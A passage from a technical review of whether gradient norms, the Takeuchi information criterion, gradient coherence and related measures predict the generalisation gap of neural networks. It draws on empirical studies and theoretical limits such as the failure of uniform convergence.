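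When training has settled at a minimum, it is possible to estimate the gap without following the path. The average gradient there is zero. If example i is removed, the remaining gradients no longer balance, and the weights move to a new minimum. For a small change, the shift is H⁻¹gᵢ/n, where H is the Hessian, and the loss on the removed example rises by gᵢ·H⁻¹gᵢ/n. Averaging over the examples gives

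gap ≈ (1/n) × trace(H⁻¹C)

where C is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, the gradient covariance at the minimum. The trace of C on its own is the mean squared per-example gradient norm. Takeuchi published the formula in 1976, and it is now known as the Takeuchi information criterion.

Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the squared gradient in each direction by the curvature there. Suppose a model has two weights. Along the first, the curvature is 10 and the mean squared gradient is 10, which contributes 1/n to the gap. Along the second, the curvature is 0.01 and the mean squared gradient is 0.1, which contributes 10/n. The second weight accounts for 1 per cent of the squared gradient norm but 91 per cent of the gap.

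In the mean-estimation example, C is 4 and H is 1, so the formula gives 4/101 = 0.0396. The leave-one-out gap levelled off at 0.04, and the small difference comes from dividing by n instead of n − 1.

If the model can represent the data source exactly and the loss is a negative log-likelihood, such as cross-entropy, C equals H. The formula reduces to the number of weights divided by n, the correction in the better-known Akaike information criterion. For the small Inception network on CIFAR-10, this correction would be 33, but guessing among the ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Counting weights fails here because its assumptions do not hold. The Takeuchi formula drops the assumption that the model is correct, but it still requires positive curvature in every direction. Deep networks have almost no curvature in many directions, and dividing by it there is meaningless.

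Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, handled this by ignoring directions whose curvature was below a fixed fraction of the largest. They shrank images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN to 7 by 7 grey pixels so they could compute the full matrices. They trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks, with three learning rates, two batch sizes and between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. Across these runs, the formula closely followed the measured gap. The trace of the Hessian alone, a measure of how flat the minimum is, predicted the gap much less well.

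Flatness alone cannot predict the generalisation gap. In the mean-estimation problem, the gap is proportional to the variance of the data, but the curvature is 1 for any data.

In a separate experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 2,000 SVHN images, varying its width and the share of random labels. The Takeuchi formula matched the generalisation gap more closely than the number of weights or sensitivity to the input did.

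They also tried a version that needs less compute, the trace of C divided by the trace of the Fisher matrix. The Fisher matrix is what C would be if the labels came from the network's own predictions, and in their runs it was close to the Hessian. The ratio is therefore a mean squared gradient norm divided by a total curvature. It was most accurate for large generalisation gaps and overestimated small ones by an amount that depended on the dataset.

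An important limitation of all these tests is that Thomas and colleagues computed the curvature and the gradient covariance on test data. This is legitimate for checking the formula, since the theory defines both matrices on the data source, but anyone with labelled test data can measure the generalisation gap directly. Using training data would not work for a network that fits its training set perfectly, because its gradients on that data vanish.

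In *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to more than 5,000 networks across 12 architectures, the largest network having about 134 million weights. They also used held-out data, and for large networks they had to approximate both matrices by their diagonals. The formula correlated well with the gap when the networks were close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network changes so little during training that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. They used the number of weights per training example as a rough indicator of this regime.

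Outside the regime the theory covers, the correlation mostly disappeared. For a small three-layer network without shortcut connections, it was negative even with the exact matrices, so the approximations were not the cause. Purely linear networks were an exception, with high correlations even when they had few weights. Naganuma and colleagues also left out batch normalisation and data augmentation, both common in practice, because these could take training further from that regime.

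They also tested the two quantities separately. In their larger experiments on MNIST and CIFAR, neither the trace of the curvature nor the trace of the gradient covariance correlated with the generalisation gap. The mean squared gradient norm at the end of training therefore did not predict the gap on its own, even in networks where combining it with curvature did.

### When examples agree

Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate agreement with two datasets of four training examples each, for a linear model with six input features. In the "random" dataset, each example has one feature of its own and none in common with the others. In the "real" dataset, each example also has the sixth feature, which predicts the label for all four. The table gives the results of gradient flow from zero weights with squared loss.

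| Quantity | "Random" dataset | "Real" dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of each gradient at the start | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient variance at the start | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accumulated gradient variance/(n − 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out gap after training | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Loss on a fifth, unseen example | 0.5 | 0.02 |

At the start of training, the gradients are longer on the "real" dataset, which generalises well, than on the "random" one. In the "random" dataset, the gradients are at right angles to each other, so training on three examples never changes the loss on the fourth. The contraction factor is zero, and the accumulated variance equals the generalisation gap. In the "real" dataset, training on one example also reduces the loss on the others, through the shared feature. The errors shrink five times as fast as in the "random" dataset, so less variance accumulates, and contraction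 removes about two thirds of that variance.

Chatterjee and Zielinski measure this agreement by the coherence

α = ‖ḡ‖² / mean of ‖gᵢ‖²

This ratio is the actual fall in loss from a small step, divided by the average fall if each example could follow its own gradient. It equals 1/(1 + gradient noise scale). Multiplying it by the number of examples, m, gives an estimate of how many examples a step for one example helps, including that one. The product is 1 if the gradients are at right angles and of equal length, and m if they are identical. For the "real" dataset, the product is 2.5 at the start.

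They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet and on a version with the images replaced by random noise. The network fitted both training sets. On the real images, the coherence of 50,000 examples, multiplied by 50,000, started near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few passes and fell back to about 1 by the end. It was around 20 during most of the learning. On the noise images, it rose and fell similarly, but its values were much lower.

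The result was less clear for AlexNet, whose peak coherence on noise images was surprisingly high, although it came later and was lower than on real images. When each layer was measured separately, the difference was clear again in the first few layers, where coherence on noise images stayed close to 1. In the upper layers, coherence was similar for both datasets. Chatterjee and Zielinski conclude that an average over the whole network is a coarse measure.

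Chatterjee and Zielinski also prove a bound on the expected gap that includes the factor √(2(1 − α)) at each step. This factor matters only when α is close to 1. At ResNet-50's peak, α was 40/50,000 = 0.0008, which lowers the factor by 0.04 per cent compared with no agreement. The bound also contains worst-case constants and the exponential growth that affects other stability proofs. They describe it as extremely loose and useful only qualitatively, and note that a network can generalise well with low coherence if it has many examples or trains only briefly.

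Liu and colleagues measure agreement separately for each weight. Their gradient signal-to-noise ratio is the square of the weight's mean gradient over the data source, divided by the variance of its gradient between examples. Their formula for the first training steps, given earlier, then applies to each weight, with 1 divided by this ratio in place of the gradient noise scale. With 1,000 examples, a ratio of 0.01 means that 91 per cent of the training improvement due to that weight carries over to new data. Liu and colleagues argue that gradient descent naturally produces high ratios in deep networks, but not in shallow models such as logistic regression, and that this helps to explain why deep networks generalise.

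Both measures describe how much of the progress in training carries over to new data, not the size of the gap. In the mean-estimation example, moving the data from a mean of 0 to a mean of 30 raises the initial coherence from 0 to 0.996, but the gap after training is 0.04 in both cases. With a mean of 30, training lowers the training loss by 450, and nearly all of that improvement carries over. With a mean of 0, the starting weight is already the best one, so there is no progress to carry over.

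## What does a larger dataset contribute, and how fast?

The number of training examples, n, affects the bounds in two ways. It appears explicitly, in a factor such as 1/n or 1/√n. It also acts through the gradients, because adding data usually changes how long training lasts and how large the gradients are during it. The formula gives the first effect, but the second has to be measured.

In the worked example for Langevin training, the bound was (10/n) × √(accumulated squared gradient norm). With 60,000 examples and a sum of 10,000, it came to 0.0167. Quadrupling the dataset lowers the bound to 0.0042 if the sum stays the same. If the sum also quadruples, the bound is (10/240,000) × 200 = 0.0083, which is only half of the original value. In general, if the sum equals a × n for some constant a, then

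(10/n) × √(an) = 10√a/√n

If the batch size and the number of passes are fixed, the number of steps grows with n. If the gradients also keep the same typical size, a 1/n bound falls only as 1/√n. The table compares this bound with Yang and Chaudhari's equation, which has no square root.

| How the sum grows with n | Bound of the form √sum/n | Gap of the form sum/n |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | 1/n | 1/n |
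| like √n | 1/n^0.75 | 1/√n |
| like n | 1/√n | constant |
| like n² | constant | grows like n |

Longer training can also cancel the benefit of more data in Chen and colleagues' leading term, Γ. For very wide networks with squared loss, they bound Γ by a quantity of order √(1 − e^(−2λT/n)), where T is the training time and λ is a lower limit on the eigenvalues of the network's kernel. If λ is fixed and T grows in proportion to n, this bound does not shrink.

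### How the gradients change as data are added

Few papers report the accumulated squared gradient norm for the same network at several dataset sizes. The closest measurement comes from Yang and Chaudhari, who trained a small network to tell even digits from odd on 50 to 10,000 MNIST images, stopping every run at the same residual norm. Multiplying their estimate of the generalisation gap by n − 1 recovers the accumulated gradient variance after contraction.

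| Examples | Measured gap | Estimated gap | Accumulated variance after contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.265 | 0.315 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.262 | 0.243 | 24 |
| 500 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 0.147 | 0.136 | 136 |
| 2,000 | 0.081 | 0.088 | 176 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 280 |

As the dataset grows 200-fold, the accumulated variance grows about 18-fold, slightly faster than √n. If the variance had stayed at 15, the estimated gap at 10,000 examples would have been 0.0015 instead of 0.028. The growth slows as the dataset gets larger. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the variance only doubles, while the measured gap falls sixfold. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the variance growth comes from larger gradients, longer training or weaker contraction, and they come from one network on an easy task.

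In the same runs, the average eigenvalue of the effective Gram matrix fell about sixfold, from 1.75 to 0.30, as the dataset grew from 50 to 10,000 examples. The initial errors also lay increasingly in directions with small eigenvalues, which lowered the estimated gap by a further factor of a little over two.

### Bounds that rise with more data

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found a much stronger hidden effect in bounds based on weight norms. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST samples of different sizes, using SGD with one example per step. They stopped training when 99 per cent of the images had a margin of at least 10, meaning the output for the right class exceeded every other output by at least 10.

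The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms, which limits how much the network can stretch its input, grew in proportion to n. The bounds multiply this distance by this product and divide by the margin and √n. They grew at least as fast as n^0.68, so making the dataset ten times larger multiplied them by at least about 4.8 and divided the test error by about 2.7.

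The table gives the approximate power of n in several of their settings. A positive number means that the quantity rises with more data.

| Network | Batch size | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024 | 1 | 0.68 | −0.43 |
| Depth 5, width 1,024 | 32 | −0.23 | −0.44 |
| One hidden layer, width 50,000 | 1 | −0.07 | −0.35 |

With larger batches or a shallower network, the bounds do fall as the dataset grows, but more slowly than the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches make the updates noisier and so move the weights further. The norms also grew with squared loss, so the growth is not specific to cross-entropy, whose minimum lies infinitely far away.

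Networks trained on two separate samples also ended with weights further apart as n grew, but every network on the straight line between their weights had the same test error. The distance between weights can therefore overstate how much the networks' predictions differ, which is also a problem for stability proofs.

The weights' distance from initialisation also suggests how the sum of squared gradient norms grows with dataset size n. If successive SGD steps were unrelated, the squared distance would be proportional to this sum. A distance growing like n^0.4 would then mean the sum grows like n^0.8, and a bound of the form √(sum)/n would fall as n^(−0.6). This is only a rough guess, because real steps are partly related.

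### A failure of uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, a proof method that shows that the training loss is close to the expected loss for every function in a set at once. The usual way to tighten a loose bound is to choose a smaller set. They make the set as small as possible, keeping only the classifiers that the algorithm produces on typical datasets, and construct a learning task where the bound is still almost vacuous.

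Each input in their problem has a short signal part, which reveals the label, and a very long part containing random noise. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step for each example, so its weights end up as the signal plus the noise from every training example. The table gives the typical output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive number means the answer is correct.

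| Data | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New examples | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training examples with the noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier is right on the training set and on nearly all new data. But it gets every example in the last row's dataset wrong, and that dataset is as likely to occur as the original training set. A uniform convergence bound has to cover this combination of classifier and dataset, so it must allow for a difference of almost 1 between training error and expected error.

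Stability works much better on this problem. Leaving out one training example lowers the network's output on that example from 36 to about 4, which is still correct, so the gap in error rate is close to zero. This can't be seen from the gradient norms, because each example's squared gradient norm is about 32 whatever the size of the dataset, and the gap in average output stays at 32. Small gradients would limit how much an example changes the output, but here the changes are large and the predictions stay correct anyway.

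A neural network behaved the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n as the number of training examples, n, grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly. The network misclassified all the moved points at every dataset size.

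Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the absolute difference between training and expected error. A one-sided bound could leave out the reversed dataset, where training error is higher than expected error. However, they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually look one-sided, are subject to the same limit. They recommend stability as an alternative to uniform convergence. Their theorem does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Chen and colleagues' proof uses uniform convergence over the functions that training could have produced, so it could fail in the same way.

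### Replies to the argument

When uniform convergence fails for a trained model, it can still be applied to a simpler stand-in. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) splits the generalisation gap into three parts: the stand-in's gap, the difference in expected loss between the two models, and the difference in their training losses. Uniform convergence handles the first part, and the other two need a separate argument. For linear regression with more features than examples, the stand-in is the model that would result from training on the same inputs without label noise. Uniform convergence works for this stand-in, although it fails for the trained model. The paper also treats a classification problem inspired by Nagarajan and Kolter's, where discarding a few bits of information gives a suitable stand-in.

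*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) instead proposes requiring the bound only for models with zero training error. The reversed dataset then causes no difficulty, because the classifier does not fit it. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) uses this idea to explain why linear regression on Gaussian data can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well. The result covers every model that fits the training data perfectly and has a sufficiently small weight norm.

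These replies show that the method can work for particular problems, mostly linear ones, but they give no tight bound for an ordinary deep network. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still cites Nagarajan and Kolter's objection and replaces worst-case constants with quantities that depend on the training path.

A bound can also depend correctly on the training set size n without using gradients. Valle-Pérez and Louis derive one from the probability that a network with random weights would produce the training labels. They tested it in more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound tracked the fall in error as the training set grew, and gave estimates of the exponent of n for different datasets. It does not account for the effects of optimiser choice or network width.

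The choice of optimiser may matter less when there is more data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compares gradient descent with random sampling as ways of finding deep binary networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In most cases, gradient descent's advantage in test accuracy shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that part of the benefit of more data comes from ruling out bad networks, regardless of the training method.

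### What recent theorems prove about rates

Two recent papers prove fast rates for standard deep networks, but under strong conditions. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies two-class problems with logistic loss. Its proof assumes that the network's gradients at the start of training, used as fixed features, can separate the classes with a margin of μ. Earlier results for deep networks with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, gave a rate of 1/√n.

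*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies regression with smooth activation functions. How fast its error bound shrinks as the dataset size n grows depends on the smoothness s of the function to be learned and on a number c between 0 and 1 that measures the richness of the network's kernel. The result requires 2s + c > 1. Under the same conditions, no method can achieve a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

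In the table, L is the depth and d is the number of input values. The entries omit constants and logarithms. The entry for Zhou and colleagues also omits a factor that depends on the width and grows exponentially with depth.

| Source and training method | Width needed | Number of steps | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Guo and colleagues, full-batch | L¹⁶/μ⁸ | enough to make the training loss small | L⁶/(μ²n) on expected loss |
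| Zhou and colleagues, full-batch | d × n^((2s+4)/(2s+c)) | n^(1/(2s+c)) | n^(−2s/(2s+c)) on excess loss |
| Zhou and colleagues, SGD | d × n^((2s+5)/(2s+c)) | n^((2s+1)/(2s+c)) | n^(−2s/(2s+c)) on excess loss |

With s = 1/2 and c = 1, the excess over the lowest achievable loss falls as 1/√n for full-batch training with about √n steps. For 60,000 examples, this requires a width of at least 60,000^2.5, or about 900 billion, before counting the other factors. The ReLU result also requires an impractical width. For three layers and a margin of 0.1, the width is about 4 × 10¹⁵ and the bound is 72,900/n, which is above 1 for the whole of MNIST.

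At these widths, the network stays close to its kernel, so guarantees for kernel methods can be transferred to it. The theorems show that gradient descent on a deep network can achieve fast rates, but they do not cover networks of ordinary width and include no measurements of gradient norms.

The assumptions can depend on the dataset size n. A fixed margin is impossible if the data source sometimes gives identical inputs opposite labels. Some older guarantees assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays above zero, but Li, Guo and colleagues cite a proof that it tends to zero as the dataset grows.

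Smoothness can hide a similar dependence. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves a stability bound for losses that are only approximately smooth. Leaving out constants, the bound is

(L + κn)^(1/(q+1)) × T^(q/(q+1)) / n

Here L is the Lipschitz constant, κ measures the departure from smoothness, q depends on the curvature and step sizes, and T is the number of steps. With q = 1 and T = n, the bound falls as 1/√n if κ is zero, but eventually stops falling for any fixed κ above zero.

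### Copies, related examples and wrong labels

The theorems count independent examples, while a file of training data may contain copies or near-copies. After one small full-batch step of size η, the expected gap is η times the variance of the average gradient. For n independent examples with gradient variance V, this is ηV/n. If the examples come in groups of k, and the gradients within a group have an average correlation of ρ, it becomes

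ηV × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/n

The dataset then has the same effect as n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent examples. The table applies this to 60,000 examples.

| Dataset | Correlation within a group | Equivalent independent examples |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | none | 60,000 |
| Ten copies of each example | 1 | 6,000 |
| Video clips of 100 frames, similar gradients | 0.5 | about 1,200 |
| Video clips of 100 frames, mostly different gradients | 0.05 | about 10,000 |

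With ten copies of each example, replacing one original changes ten training examples. The Langevin bound in the worked example is therefore 0.167, not 0.0167. Removing only one copy would have a misleadingly small effect because the other nine remain. Testing on frames from the training clips would also hide the problem. However, identical examples drawn independently, as in the two-point problem, count separately.

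Wrong labels also limit the benefit of more data. Suppose 20 per cent of the labels, in both the training data and new data, are drawn at random from ten classes. No predictor can then have an error rate below 18 per cent on new data, so a network that memorises every training label has a generalisation gap of at least 0.18, however large n is. As with fully random labels, the accumulated squared gradient norm in the Langevin bound must then grow at least as fast as n². More data can still improve the network's accuracy on correctly labelled examples.

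In Yang and Chaudhari's runs on 2,000 MNIST images, the accumulated variance after contraction was about 3,060 with random labels, compared with 264 with true labels.

### One pass over fresh data

In one-pass training, the weights do not depend on an example until they are updated on it. The loss on that example just before the update therefore equals, on average, the expected loss on new data. Since the training curve already estimates test performance, there is no generalisation gap to predict.

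The final network can still have a slightly lower loss on examples it has already trained on than on new ones, because each update lowers the loss on its own examples a little more than on others. In the mean-estimation problem with a variance of 4, one-pass SGD leaves a gap of about 4/n once training is long enough, which is 0.04 for 100 examples and 0.00004 for 100,000.

More data helps here by allowing more steps that directly lower the expected loss. Let G be the gradient of the expected loss, H its Hessian, C the covariance of the per-example gradients and b the batch size. For a small step of size η, the expected change in the expected loss is approximately

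−η‖G‖² + (η²/2) × [ G·HG + trace(HC)/b ]

The first term measures progress, and the term containing C measures how much noisy gradients reduce it. Disagreement between examples still slows learning, but it doesn't create a generalisation gap.

The test loss can therefore stay above its minimum even when the gap is small. In the mean-estimation problem with single-example batches and a constant step size of 0.1, the expected loss settles at 0.105 above its minimum, however many examples follow. If the step size instead falls as 1/t, where t is the step number, the weight becomes the average of the examples seen so far. The excess loss is then 2/n, which keeps falling as n grows.

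Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier theorem on one-pass SGD for shallow networks with smooth activations. It gives the same rate as theirs when s is between 1/2 and 1, but it requires a width that grows exponentially with n.

### Repeating a limited supply of text

A language model that sees each piece of text once is in nearly the same position. From the second pass onwards, the weights already depend on the text, so the training loss tends to be lower than the loss on new text. Yang and Chaudhari show that the variance term in their equation keeps the same form for SGD on average, provided that batches are larger than the group of examples left out, so the equation can also describe repeated passes.

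The one-step formula of Liu and colleagues, 1/(1 + noise scale/n), roughly estimates how much text is enough. The table uses a noise scale of one million tokens, about what Aach and colleagues measured for language models.

| Different tokens in the training text | Share of the improvement that carries over |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 99.9 per cent |
| 100 million | 99 per cent |
| 10 million | 91 per cent |
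| 1 million | 50 per cent |

The number of passes over the text does not appear in the formula, but it affects the noise scale. As the model fits the repeated text, the average training gradient can shrink much faster than the variance, which raises the noise scale. If the noise scale rose to 100 million, only half of any further improvement on a training text of 100 million tokens would carry over to new text.

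The shares in the table are probably too high for a model that has made many passes over its training text, because the formula becomes less accurate once the weights fit that text. The formula also treats tokens as independent, although those in the same document are related. Determining when more passes stop helping therefore requires measuring the loss on text kept out of training.

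## How well do gradient norms predict test performance next to other signals?

Most experiments so far compared a gradient measure with the generalisation gap while varying only one or two settings. A stricter test is to train many networks with different settings, check whether the measure ranks their gaps correctly, and compare it with simpler signals such as training loss.

### How to test a predictor

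Kendall's rank correlation, τ, shows how well a measure ranks trained networks by their gap. The measure ranks a pair of networks correctly if the one with the larger value also has the larger gap. Over all pairs, τ is the share ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, with ties counting as neither. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. Without ties, a τ of 0.3 means that the measure ranks 65% of pairs correctly.

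A confounder can produce a high τ. Suppose we train six networks with two learning rates and three widths. The three networks with the high learning rate have generalisation gaps of 10, 11 and 12 points, and the other three have gaps of 20, 21 and 22. A measure that equals 1 at the high learning rate and 2 at the low one correctly orders all nine pairs with different learning rates and ties on the other six. Its τ is 9/15 = 0.6, although it reflects only the learning rate. A gradient norm could get a high τ in the same way, because the learning rate affects both the gradients and the gap.

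Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, use a score called Ψ that is harder to inflate. They calculate τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, average over all such groups, and then average over the settings. In their experiments, a measure that captured depth perfectly and ranked networks of equal depth at random would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of 0.11.

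Ψ does not remove the confounder entirely, because when only the learning rate changes, the learning rate may still drive both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculate a conditional mutual information. Once we know up to two of the settings of a pair of networks, some uncertainty remains about which network has the larger gap, and the conditional mutual information is the share of that uncertainty that the measure removes. They report the lowest value over all choices of those settings.

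The stopping rule matters too. If every run lasts for the same number of steps, some networks fit the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone can predict the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues instead stopped each run when its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01.

### Gradient variance against sharpness and weight norms

Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three choices for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), giving 2,187 combinations. With five repetitions and a further set on SVHN, they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 measures. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results. The last two rows show how well the true generalisation gap would score after adding random noise with the stated standard deviation.

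| Measure | τ | Ψ | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient variance after one pass | 0.070 | 0.098 | 0.001 |
| Gradient variance at the end | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Sharpness bound, unscaled | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.022 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.013 |
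| Bound from spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Final training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.004 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |
| True gap plus noise of 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10 per cent. The scaled version lets large weights change more than small ones. The path norm combines the squared weights along every route from input to output.

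At the end of training, gradient variance gets about 66 per cent of pairs right, compared with 74 per cent for scaled sharpness. Gradient variance does about as well as the path norm and far better than the norm of the weights. Its correlation is positive for all seven settings, from 0.12 for dropout to 0.45 for batch size. By the end of these runs the average gradient should be small, so the variance should be close to the mean squared per-example gradient norm.

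The timing of the measurement makes a large difference. After one pass through the data, gradient variance ranks only 53 or 54 per cent of pairs correctly, and when only depth changes it tends to rank networks in the wrong order (−0.52). Jiang and colleagues did not test the sum over the training path, which most of the theorems use. They also kept the number of training examples fixed, so their study tests the claim about gradients but not the claim about dataset size.

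Naganuma and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between the trace of the gradient covariance and the generalisation gap in their larger experiments. They used held-out data and 12 architectures, while Jiang and colleagues used variants of a single architecture, all trained to the same loss. Gradient variance may therefore predict the gap better among similar networks than across different designs.

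### Asking for success in every setting

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst case, since an average can hide consistent failures. They compare two settings that differ in only one respect, such as a depth of 3 against a depth of 4. For each comparison they calculate the sign-error, which is the share of network pairs that a measure ranks wrongly. Random guessing would score 0.5. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error over all comparisons.

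They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size, using ten random seeds for each. They tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs, leaving out comparisons where the difference in generalisation gap was too small to distinguish from noise. This left only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons.

All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each got at least one comparison wrong with every seed. One of the better measures, based on how much random noise the weights tolerate, did well when depth changed from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all of its failures were on CIFAR-10. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but a few bounds based on weight norms sometimes rose with more data, mainly for shallow, narrow networks.

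None of the 24 measures uses gradients, so the study does not directly test gradient variance. However, the results of Jiang and colleagues suggest that gradient variance would also fail. When only dropout changes, its correlation is 0.12, which means it ranks about 44 per cent of pairs wrongly. Ranking by the true gap with 2 points of noise added would get about 17 per cent wrong, so noise of that size cannot account for all the errors.

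Dziugaite and colleagues also fitted a straight line to predict the size of the generalisation gap from each measure. Many of these predictions had a smaller worst-case error than a constant guess. A measure can therefore help predict generalisation even if it fails as a general theory.

### Limits on any measure

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that some of this unreliability is unavoidable. Its first main result is about formulas that use only the training set and the trained network. Suppose there are d possible inputs, all equally likely, and a network can represent every two-class labelling of them. The network trains on at most d/2 of these inputs and fits them perfectly.

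The same training labels are consistent with many complete labellings. In one case, the true labels match the network's predictions everywhere, so its error is zero. In another, the labels of the unseen inputs are unrelated to its predictions, so it gets about half of them wrong and its overall error is at least a quarter. The training set and the network can be identical in both cases, so any formula that estimates error from them must give the same answer for both and be wrong by at least an eighth in one. Gastpar and colleagues show that such failures affect a large share of the possible combinations of learning algorithm and data source.

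A gradient norm at the final weights is a formula of this kind. A sum over the training path also depends on the training algorithm, so this result does not cover it, but Gastpar and colleagues have another theorem for that case. If an algorithm learns some tasks well, and a training set from one of them can look like one from a task it cannot learn, then no estimate can be accurate on both tasks. In their example with 11 classes, the error is always either 0 or 10/11. For algorithms that favour one family of solutions, any estimate is wrong by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4.

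These theorems require a measure to work for every data source, including ones where the labels are unrelated to the images, so a gradient norm could still rank similar networks correctly on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound should state which data sources or algorithms it is meant for, and they acknowledge that other researchers may interpret the results differently. The theorems do not apply to estimates from a held-out set, because it supplies labels that the training set does not contain.

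### Gradient norms in diffusion models

*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues, 2025) tests gradient norms on networks that learn to remove noise from data. The loss is the squared error in the predicted noise, and the generalisation gap is the difference between this loss on test data and on training data.

Their theory uses the high-probability bound of Mou and colleagues for Langevin training. They trained small networks on a mixture of nine Gaussian distributions in four dimensions, with full batches, five step sizes and 512 to 8,192 examples. They compared the gap with

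√( step size × inverse temperature × average squared gradient norm / n )

The predicted values correlated well with the generalisation gap, especially when the added noise was weak, but they were much larger than the gap. The step size and n both varied and both appear in the formula, so some of the correlation could come from them rather than from the gradients.

Dupuis and colleagues then studied Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and adds no noise. Their measure for Adam is the batch size b times the squared norm of the batch gradient, averaged over the last 200 steps. They motivate it with a heuristic, but it could also work because the variance part of the batch gradient's squared norm shrinks in proportion to 1/b, which multiplying by b cancels. When the average gradient is small, the result is close to the mean squared norm of the per-example gradients.

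They trained image generators on 702 pictures of butterflies and on 1,020 pictures of flowers, and found a strong correlation with the gap on both. The table gives rank correlations calculated from their listed results for 16 runs on the flowers, with four learning rates and four batch sizes. "Spread of the training path", one of their other measures, treats the losses on the training images at each of 5,000 further steps as a point and is the total length of the shortest set of links that connects all the points.

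| Measure | τ with the gap | τ with the test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size × squared gradient norm | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Squared gradient norm alone | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Spread of the training path | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Batch size ÷ learning rate | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Low training loss | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The squared gradient norm that training software normally plots is almost useless for ranking these generalisation gaps. When runs differ only in batch size, it ranks every pair in the wrong order, because a larger batch lowers the norm by averaging out more of the gradient variance, while the gap grows. Multiplying the squared norm by the batch size corrects this, and the corrected measure ranks all four runs at each learning rate correctly.

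However, the batch size divided by the learning rate predicts the gap better than either gradient measure, and we know it before training starts. The gradient measure predicts the test loss better. With only 16 runs, neither difference is strong evidence. The runs also all lasted 200,000 steps, about 780 passes through the flowers with batches of 4 and 25,000 with batches of 128, so the large-batch runs fitted the training data more closely. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping training at a fixed loss.

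On MNIST, the correlation was strong for most settings but did not hold for some runs with a high training loss. Dupuis and colleagues conclude that the measure is more informative once a network is close to convergence.

### The gradient of the final layer

In a paper from January 2026, Wu and Summa (2026), in *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, propose using a gradient norm to choose between checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training. They differentiate the loss only with respect to the weights of the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. For one example, this gradient is

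(p − y) zᵀ

where p is the list of predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, and z is the list of features. Its norm is ‖p − y‖ × ‖z‖, so it is small when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Wu and Summa average the gradient over a batch before taking the norm.

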